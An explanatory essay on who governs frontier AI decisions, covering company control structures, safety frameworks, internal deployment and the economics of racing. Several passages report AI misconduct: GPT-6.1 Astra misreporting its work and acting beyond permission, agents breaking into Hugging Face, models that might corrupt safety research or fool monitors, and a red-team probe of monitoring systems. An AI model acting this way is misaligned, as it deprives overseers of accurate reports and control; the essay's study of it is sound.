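# Who should shape frontier AI: company leaders, their employees, or open release

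## The decisions in dispute and the three parties who might make them

A frontier model is an AI model among the most generally capable of its time. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, so only a handful of companies build them. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States. Models from Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are some months behind.

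In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models and on how societies govern them, and rejects the idea that the risk is fixed. If Amodei is right, it matters a good deal who makes those choices. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks whether the AI industry should be free to police itself at all.

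This dispute has three main answers. One leaves the decisions with the companies' leaders. Another gives more say to the people who work for them. The third spreads control to anyone who wants it, which is roughly what happens when a company publishes a model for download. (Many people prefer a fourth answer, elected governments.)

Between the first plan for a model and its daily use, someone has to decide how much computing power to devote to it, what behaviour to train into it, which tests to require, whether the company's own staff may use it, who else gets access, whether to publish the model itself, and which customers or uses to refuse.

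### One model from plan to use

Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because Anthropic published a long account of how it handled the model. The account omits only the earliest decision, on computing power. Training begins with pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. A company's leaders decide how large that run will be and when it will start, before anyone knows exactly what it will produce.

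Anthropic publicly made this kind of decision about a later model. ABC News (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions. No incident had forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

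After pretraining, developers train a model further to shape how it behaves. Anthropic trains its Claude models towards the conduct described in a document it calls a constitution. Whoever writes that document influences every later conversation. The company also keeps a "helpful only" version of the model, without safeguards, for testing. Both versions have much the same abilities, but they differ in what they will do for a user because of choices people at the company made.

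Next, the company tests the model. Anthropic's rules for testing are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a safety framework, a company's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company develops it further or releases it. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary in the system card for Mythos Preview, the document that reports how the company tested the model. In outline, staff examine several versions of the model from different points in training. They use automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, and attempts by outside experts to draw out harmful behaviour. Specialists write up the findings and colleagues comment on them. One official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then makes the final decision on how the new model changes the company's assessment of risk.

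Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic took their results into account. But the company writes the rules and can change them. In February 2026 it revised its policy to put less weight on whether a model had crossed a fixed threshold and more on an overall judgment of risk. Anthropic had a practical reason to rely on judgment with Mythos Preview, which scored so well on many of the most objective tests that they were no longer very informative. The company therefore relied on noisier evidence, such as trends over time and its staff's impressions.

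The decision to use a model internally is easy to overlook because it involves no public release. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour alignment review before widespread use inside the company, its first such review. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, more than a month before the system card came out. A separate Anthropic risk report describes heavy internal use of the model for coding and generating data. A company can therefore gain a good deal from a model, and take considerable risks with it, before the public has heard of it. In November Anthropic introduced an experimental 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails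 in new essay*).

Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave outside access only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. According to the system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, so the most consequential restriction on the model came from the judgment of the people in charge.

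Two months later the company took a middle course. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one underlying model released in two forms. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, while the general public got Fable 5, with extra classifiers, which are programs that detect requests on sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older, weaker model answers instead, and the user is told. A company that keeps control of a model can therefore offer it at different strengths to different people, rather than giving everyone full access or none.

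A company cannot always decide alone who may use its models. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

Anthropic has kept the Claude models on its own and its partners' computers. The French company Mistral instead chose to release the weights of its Large 4 model, and chose when to do it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that Mistral put the model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in October 2026, after three more weeks of training had raised its scores in coding and cyber defence.

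The remaining decision is whom to turn away. Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, but it has continued to refuse to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. An analysis from Fudan University describes these two refusals as the company's red lines. Anthropic also refuses to let people use Fable 5 to build frontier models of their own, and it uses classifiers to detect attempts. It says it worries about speeding up developers who lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already barred customers from building competing models with Claude, so it has both a safety reason and a commercial reason for this refusal, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each counted.

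### Weights, and what "open" means

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Running the model means passing an input, such as a question, through a long series of calculations that use those numbers, so no one can run it without them. The weights are very expensive to produce, but they are stored as computer files, which cost almost nothing to copy. Much of the argument over open release stems from this difference in cost.

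The developer of a closed model, such as Fable 5, keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service run by the developer or its partners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of access to closed models, from those that outsiders cannot use at all, through chatbot apps and connections for other companies' software, to services that allow fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour, and customers still do this on the developer's terms.

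An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, run and modify. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, is a strong current example. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match the earlier scores of closed ones, and on 3 December 2026 put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. News reports often call such models "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, object that this overstates how transparent they are, because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. Someone with only the weights could not rebuild the model from scratch.

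Open-source AI is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative's formal definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without seeking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The developer may withhold data that it cannot legally or practically share, but must describe that data fully. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gives the example of OLMo, which the research institute Ai2 released with its training data and code as well as its weights.

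Few prominent releases go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information on data that the definition requires. For most questions about control, though, the weights are the important part, because they alone are enough to run a model or change which requests it refuses. Training data and code help people understand or reproduce the model.

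### What leaders, employees and outsiders can each do

Company leaders have the authority to make all seven decisions in the first instance, subject to the law and their boards. They delegate many of these decisions, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Officer, but they choose who holds such roles and can change the policy.

Employees rarely have the formal power to approve or forbid a release, but they can refuse to carry out work, or warn a manager, the board, a regulator or the public. They also supply most of what their leaders know. Specialists on staff test a model and write up the results, and a chief executive relies on their account when approving its release. That gives employees some influence even when nobody is protesting.

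Outsiders who have the weights can run and modify the model without the company's agreement. They can make nearly every decision after pretraining for their own copy. They can train it to behave differently, remove safeguards, skip the tests, and serve customers whom the developer would have turned away. They have no such power over the company. Someone who downloads Mistral's model, for example, has no say in what Mistral trains next or how its staff use it. Outsiders without the weights have only the access the developer sells or grants them.

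The boundaries between the three groups are blurry. Senior researchers are usually shareholders as well as employees, and their interests as owners may not match their worries as scientists. It also isn't clear whether owning shares gives them a reason to oppose delays, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. Leaders sometimes join their staff, too. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the 1,324 employees of frontier companies who signed an open letter in July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

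Open release overlaps most with company leadership. At the frontier, outsiders normally get the weights because a developer's leaders decided to publish them, and those leaders can keep the next version closed. There are exceptions. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Thieves can also take weights that nobody meant to publish.

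### Four tests for any decision-maker

The same four questions apply to a chief executive, a research team and someone who has downloaded an open model: does the party know enough, can it stop a bad decision, does it answer to anyone, and can anyone undo its mistakes?

Company insiders start out knowing much more about a model than outsiders do, because they see it months earlier and can examine versions that never leave the company. They still miss things. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and it was not confident that it had found every such problem. Outsiders know especially little about companies' internal use of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies work still to be done on ways to alert outside authorities when a company's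 internal use of AI crosses regulatory thresholds.

Each of the three parties has limited power to stop a bad decision. A chief executive can halt a training run at one company, but its rivals can carry on. Özcan and colleagues point out that one developer may judge a model too dangerous to publish and another may publish a similar one after hardly any testing. An employee can refuse to work, but this stops a project only if that person is hard to replace or many others also refuse. Outsiders who have a model's weights can do many things the developer would not have done, but they cannot prevent the developer, or one another, from doing anything.

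Karpf's doubt about self-regulation matters for accountability because a company can decide how closely to follow a voluntary framework. Özcan and colleagues add that outsiders cannot verify whether developers follow the frameworks they publish. Still, a court can identify and locate a company and reach its assets, while someone who downloads a model may be anonymous and in another country. Licences can forbid particular uses but can be hard to enforce. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

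Open and closed models differ most on the last test. The company that hosts a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. Once weights are public, no one can recall them. Hugging Face can take down its copy, which puts off casual users, but copies on other sites and private computers remain, and their owners need not install any later fix. A company that holds a model back can still publish it later.

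Some decisions about closed models can't be reversed either. If an attacker uses one to break into a hospital's computers, withdrawing the model afterwards doesn't undo the damage. The weights may also be stolen, and they would then be as hard to recall as published ones. Anthropic judged that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

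## How company leaders hold and use their authority

Shareholders elect a company's directors, usually once a year, and vote on a few large matters such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, but almost never on an AI model. The directors appoint the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approve major spending. The chief executive controls the budget and the staff, and makes nearly all other decisions together with the managers below.

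A board can order a chief executive to cancel a release, but it has to learn of a problem in time, and most of what directors know about a model comes from the chief executive's own staff. The board's strongest sanction is dismissal, which doesn't always last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned as chief executive within a week.

Votes also don't have to follow ownership. Many technology companies give founders shares with ten votes each and issue the public shares with one vote each. If a founder holds all the ten-vote shares, and they make up a fraction x of the company's shares, the founder has 10x / (10x + 1 − x) of the votes. This is more than half when x is greater than 1/11. Such a founder can therefore outvote all other shareholders with a little over 9% of the shares, and choose the board that is supposed to supervise the chief executive.

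### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Directors must also consider the people materially affected by the company's conduct (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

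In practice this gives directors more freedom without specifying how they should use it. If they hold back a profitable model because it seems dangerous, they can cite the mission to any shareholder who complains, but they can also cite it if they release the model, since they may sincerely believe that humanity is better off with their company at the frontier. Delaware law applies a very forgiving standard to decisions about the balance, protecting any that are informed and disinterested unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved them.

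Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the interests they must consider. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A person harmed by a model can't sue on this ground, even though the directors were supposed to consider that person's interests. Shareholders can also vote to give up benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by 2024.

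A company's legal form is by itself a weak check on its leaders. Who elects the directors matters more, and that differs considerably among the leading companies.

### Who controls five leading developers

OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, initially owned about 26% of the operating company, OpenAI Group. The foundation also holds special shares that let it alone appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors, whatever the size of its stake. Those directors can dismiss the chief executive.

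The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, this committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when a model has passed the company's own thresholds. On paper, this is the strongest veto over releases at any of the five companies. OpenAI Group's directors must also disregard shareholders' returns when they decide on safety and security.

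The committee's independence is more limited. At the start, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so the Foundation was largely supervising itself. However, it does answer to state attorneys general, who can take action against a charity that neglects its purpose and don't need to own shares to do so.

Anthropic also gives a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over its board. A special class of stock lets the Trust elect and remove some of the directors. Its five trustees have backgrounds in areas such as AI safety and national security, and Anthropic says it designed the arrangement to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic describes the Trust's job as choosing directors and advising the board and management, which gives it no direct say over a release. If the trustees thought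 a model too dangerous, they could give advice or change some of the directors.

The Trust has had less control over Anthropic's board than its right to elect a majority suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, lists the directors as of early October 2026. The Trust was entitled to elect four of the seven, but one of its seats was empty. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei breaks ties as chief executive, so the Trust's directors could not outvote him and the other directors shareholders had elected. The agreement that governs the Trust was also not public, so outsiders could not see how the Trust might be dissolved.

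Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public, creates five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven co-founders get 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single share, while the Trust elects most of the board (Popular AI (2026), *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The co-founders need to keep only that share to retain those votes, whereas founders elsewhere need to keep a fair number of their ten-vote shares to stay in control.

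Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust would run the company once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz expects the founders to remain in charge indefinitely and sees the Trust as serving good corporate governance rather than AI safety. A board chosen mostly by the Trust could still dismiss Amodei, but the trustees would probably lose if the other founders and the staff took Amodei's side. The employees' votes give them a formal power that staff at most companies lack.

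The other three companies have no outside body of this kind. At Alphabet, which owns Google, co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half of the votes. If they lost confidence in the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, they could replace directors until the board agreed with them.

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chair and chief executive and holds roughly 60% of its votes. The directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Elon Musk is in much the same position at SpaceX, where he is chief executive and holds most of the votes. SpaceX bought xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026. xAI is now one division of a rocket and satellite company, whose directors have a lot to supervise besides AI.

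| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group's directors, whom the Foundation appoints and removes | The chief executive, the board, or the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the Trust elects; founders and employees together can overrule the Trust | The chief executive or the board; the Trust only indirectly, through its choice of directors |
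| Alphabet | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | The chief executive or the board |
| Meta | The board on paper, but Zuckerberg can replace it | Zuckerberg, or a board willing to defy Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | The board on paper, but Musk can replace it | Musk, or a board willing to defy Musk |

### From a test result to a decision

None of these boards can examine every model in detail, so companies write safety frameworks. These are meant to settle part of each decision before anyone has a finished product and a launch date to protect.

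In a complete framework, the company would first state how much risk it is willing to accept, as the probability and severity of some harm. Since nobody can measure that risk directly, the company would choose a test result as a proxy, such as a model's success at breaking into well-defended computers. It would then set the safeguards required at each level of danger. If a model reached a level for which the company couldn't provide the required safeguards, the company would stop development or release until it could.

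OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 followed this pattern fairly closely. The company's rules rate a model's cybersecurity ability as "critical" if it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In August, after running its own tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company then expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

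OpenAI later classified Astra as critical, the first of its models to get that label. OpenAI says it isolated the systems on which it develops such models more strictly, encrypted saved copies, monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. It then released the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

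The framework clearly made a difference, because it gave the test result a label that carried obligations. But people working for the company that wanted to sell the model still had to decide whether they could "rule out" a capability and whether the new safeguards were good enough.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues tried to measure how far such documents bind companies in general. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they recorded the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

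Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
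| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which is odd because a company can appoint a risk officer or bring in its internal auditors at any time, without a scientific breakthrough. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

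The wording of the frameworks also gives leaders considerable discretion. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several judge their own risks partly by what competitors are doing, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

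These scores need some care because Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. They checked whether a commitment was present, without judging how good it was. They also graded companies against a benchmark from a paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was on their team. The researchers say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The frameworks also change, and Anthropic rewrote its own two months later. Still, the finding about vague language doesn't depend much on the scoring, since anyone can read the frameworks and look for a firm promise to stop.

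Companies' safety frameworks matter more now that laws refer to them. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Lawyers can't yet say with confidence what would count as a violation. The law may also encourage vague frameworks, because a company that commits to less is less likely to violate its framework. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

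### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a better version of Astra, within weeks of the original, and expected to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). On 28 September the company confirmed it would not release the model.

OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes two ways the model was worse than its predecessor. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. These faults are serious in a model that people leave to work unsupervised on their computers.

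The new version could complete more difficult tasks without help, and it wrote better. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had also improved on "laziness", but that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to the user. OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of how it behaved. The sacrifice was limited, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and OpenAI expected its later models to be more capable still. Even so, Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

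Jain explained the decision to the press, but neither IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) nor Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* names the person or group that made it. Neither report mentions the Safety and Security Committee, which may have used its veto, threatened to use it, or had nothing to do with the decision. The committee's role is the most important fact about the episode for anyone trying to judge whether OpenAI's structure works.

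OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal had broken the story, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The public then learned the model's name, that it had failed, and the two kinds of fault, but the press reports gave no test scores or pass mark. IANS noted that OpenAI had not said when, or whether, the model could meet its requirements.

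OpenAI had been far more open about the version it did release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deception, obedience to restrictions and use inside the company, along with alignment evaluations by two outside groups, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. A company has good reason to publish that much about a product it wants people to trust, and less reason to do so for a model it has withdrawn, although a failed model could teach other developers more.

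### Models that only the company uses

The September decision was about release. Jain said OpenAI also wanted its development to be safe inside the company, but spoke of an "extremely high bar" for shipping to users. The reports don't establish whether staff could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra.

Most outside checks begin when a company offers a model to outsiders. Customers can then complain or leave, journalists and academics can test it, and the company usually publishes a system card. None of this happens when only staff use a model. The gap between what companies use and what they sell can also be large. Within days of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Outsiders learned how capable that model was because OpenAI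 chose to tell them.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains why companies' internal use of their models can be dangerous. Companies increasingly give their best models privileged work, such as writing the code that trains new models, producing training data and carrying out safety research. A model with bad aims, or one that an intruder had tampered with, could distort the safety research, leave weaknesses in the code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. The fault might then appear in later products without anyone knowing its source. A few insiders could also misuse a system far stronger than anything available to the people who might want to stop them.

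The law partly covers how companies use their own models internally. SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments. The European code of practice asks companies to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal use a company must disclose or make public, so a regulator depends heavily on what the company decides to report.

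Companies have set some limits on themselves. OpenAI says some of its rules cover internal development as well as release. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in the summer of 2026, it paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its security, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted one of these on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements, which it had set itself, were in place. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, admitted to Axios that the company had no formal policy for telling the public about serious incidents. He wanted one and said other companies lacked one too.

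Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies disclose what their internal models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. Their more precise questions include how long models work without a person steering them, what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to train a model to fool its own monitors. Answers would let outsiders estimate how much damage an internal accident could do before anyone noticed.

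Companies have good reasons to be reluctant to share details of how they use a model. Those details could reveal research methods, or help an attacker or the model itself to get round the safeguards. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might also lead its rivals to do the same. The researchers propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outside reviewers. Some evidence suggests that such access is useful. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

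Anthropic had agreed to that exercise, but a company with more to hide might not. Charnock and colleagues concede that even with summaries, what a company does in private could alarm a regulator or reviewer. They argue that leaders should still want to find such problems before they become serious incidents or lead to legal action.

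## The case for leaving decisions to company leaders, and the pressure of competition

Only an AI company's leaders can trade one part of its work against another. An engineer may understand a training run better than the chief executive, and a security specialist may know how a thief would reach the weights, but neither can move staff from training to security. In November 2026, Anthropic's leaders moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Employees could have asked for this, but leaders had to order it and accept the commercial cost.

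Securing the weights also takes central authority. A company has to decide who may log in, what to encrypt and how much inconvenience its researchers must accept. It has to apply the same rules to every team, because a thief could steal the weights through whichever team had the weakest protections.

Leaders who control the weights can discover mistakes while they are still small. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few partners, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited group before its paying customers. If early users discover a fault, the company can fix it, withdraw the model or decline to launch. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for catching misuse were not yet good enough. Anthropic had also limited its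 staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

A chief executive can do such things in an afternoon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A law that arrives two years late may regulate models nobody uses any more.

Leaders are also easier to hold responsible than a crowd of anonymous users, and Amodei accepts this, at least in principle. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval a passage in which he writes that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI statute should not excuse them. Mowshowitz adds that liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it is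 worth, so the threat of damages is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters, which are the ones that worry people most about frontier AI.

All of this gives leaders the means to be careful. Whether they use them depends a good deal on their competitors.

### Staying at the frontier in order to influence it

Amodei argues that a careful company does more good by building frontier models than by holding back out of caution, because several other organisations can build them anyway. He calls the intended result a "Race to the Top". Other developers can copy the safety techniques that the careful company publishes, its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry, and its good practices attract recruits whom rivals also want.

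When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei admits to a tension in this strategy, because a company has more influence when it leads but also speeds up everyone else. Amodei thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but that its record supports the strategy overall.

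Mowshowitz is less persuaded. Anthropic's example draws other companies into better safety practices but also into a faster race to superintelligence, which is a poor trade if, as Mowshowitz thinks, even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for leading. Mowshowitz worries less about recruitment, but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whichever practice they think the company wants to hear about, and so mislead its rivals about what recruits value.

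Anthropic has made a related argument against stopping alone. In a statement first reported by The Deep View and quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), the company said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider public deliberation that is missing. This is plausible, but any company in the race, including a reckless one, could say the same. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning and was preparing to sell shares on the basis of a potential $30 trillion market. If every company slowed by the same amount, the leader would keep its lead.

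### Why two companies race when both would rather slow down

Competition can push companies to race even if no one is greedy or foolish. As an invented example, suppose companies A and B share a market worth 10 units. If they develop AI at the same pace, each gets 5. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 8 and the slower company gets 2. Racing also makes an accident more likely, and an accident at either company hurts both through lawsuits, lost customers and harsh new laws. Suppose each company that races adds 2 units to each company's expected losses.

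| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each leader can sincerely want both companies to slow down, say so in public, and still race.

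Whether companies race depends on how much harm they expect to suffer themselves. A company that races gains 3 units of the market and loses 2 from the added risk. If the expected loss were 4, each company would slow down regardless of what the other did. A leader who thinks that racing will probably destroy everything, including the company, has no reason to race. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he thinks it can be done.

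The table leaves out harm to everyone else. If each company that raced also imposed a loss of 100 on the public, neither company's best choice would change. The strongest argument against leaving the pace to company leaders is that even clever, well-informed leaders will take too much risk if they count mainly the risk to themselves.

A few things could break the result:

- **A penalty or a reward.** Racing is better by only 1 unit in either column. A fine of more than 1 for racing would reverse both companies' choices, and so would an equally large reward for caution from customers, recruits or investors. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is a bet on that reward.
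- **A large lead.** The table treats the companies as equals. A company that is a year ahead can slow down for a few months and still be first, though it then has a smaller lead to spend next time.
- **Repetition.** Companies make this choice many times. Suppose each slows down as long as the other does, but races in every later round once it catches the other racing.

Suppose the companies face this choice repeatedly, and let *w* be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. Slowing in every round is worth 5/(1 − *w*). Racing now brings 6 in this round and 1 in each later round, which is worth 6 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Slowing is at least as good whenever *w* is 1/5 or more, so even a rather impatient company would cooperate.

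This works only if each company can see what the other is doing. If a company can race in secret for *k* rounds before its rival notices, the condition becomes *wᵏ* ≥ 1/5. For four rounds, *w* has to be at least 0.67. Outsiders can't easily see how companies use their models internally, so secret racing is a real possibility. That possibility explains much of the interest in giving outside evaluators access.

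There also have to be later rounds. If AI begins to improve itself so quickly that whoever is ahead this year can never be caught, the threat to race next year won't deter anyone. Unfortunately, this same prospect makes many people want to slow down.

### September 2026: the leaders agree

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees signed in July, said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), who heads one of those companies, made much the same point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed that they slow down together.

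Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned and more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

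When people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

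The plan has three parts: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but it needed others for the rest. Amodei explained that coordination would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was asking everybody to move at once to the square in the table where each company gets 5.

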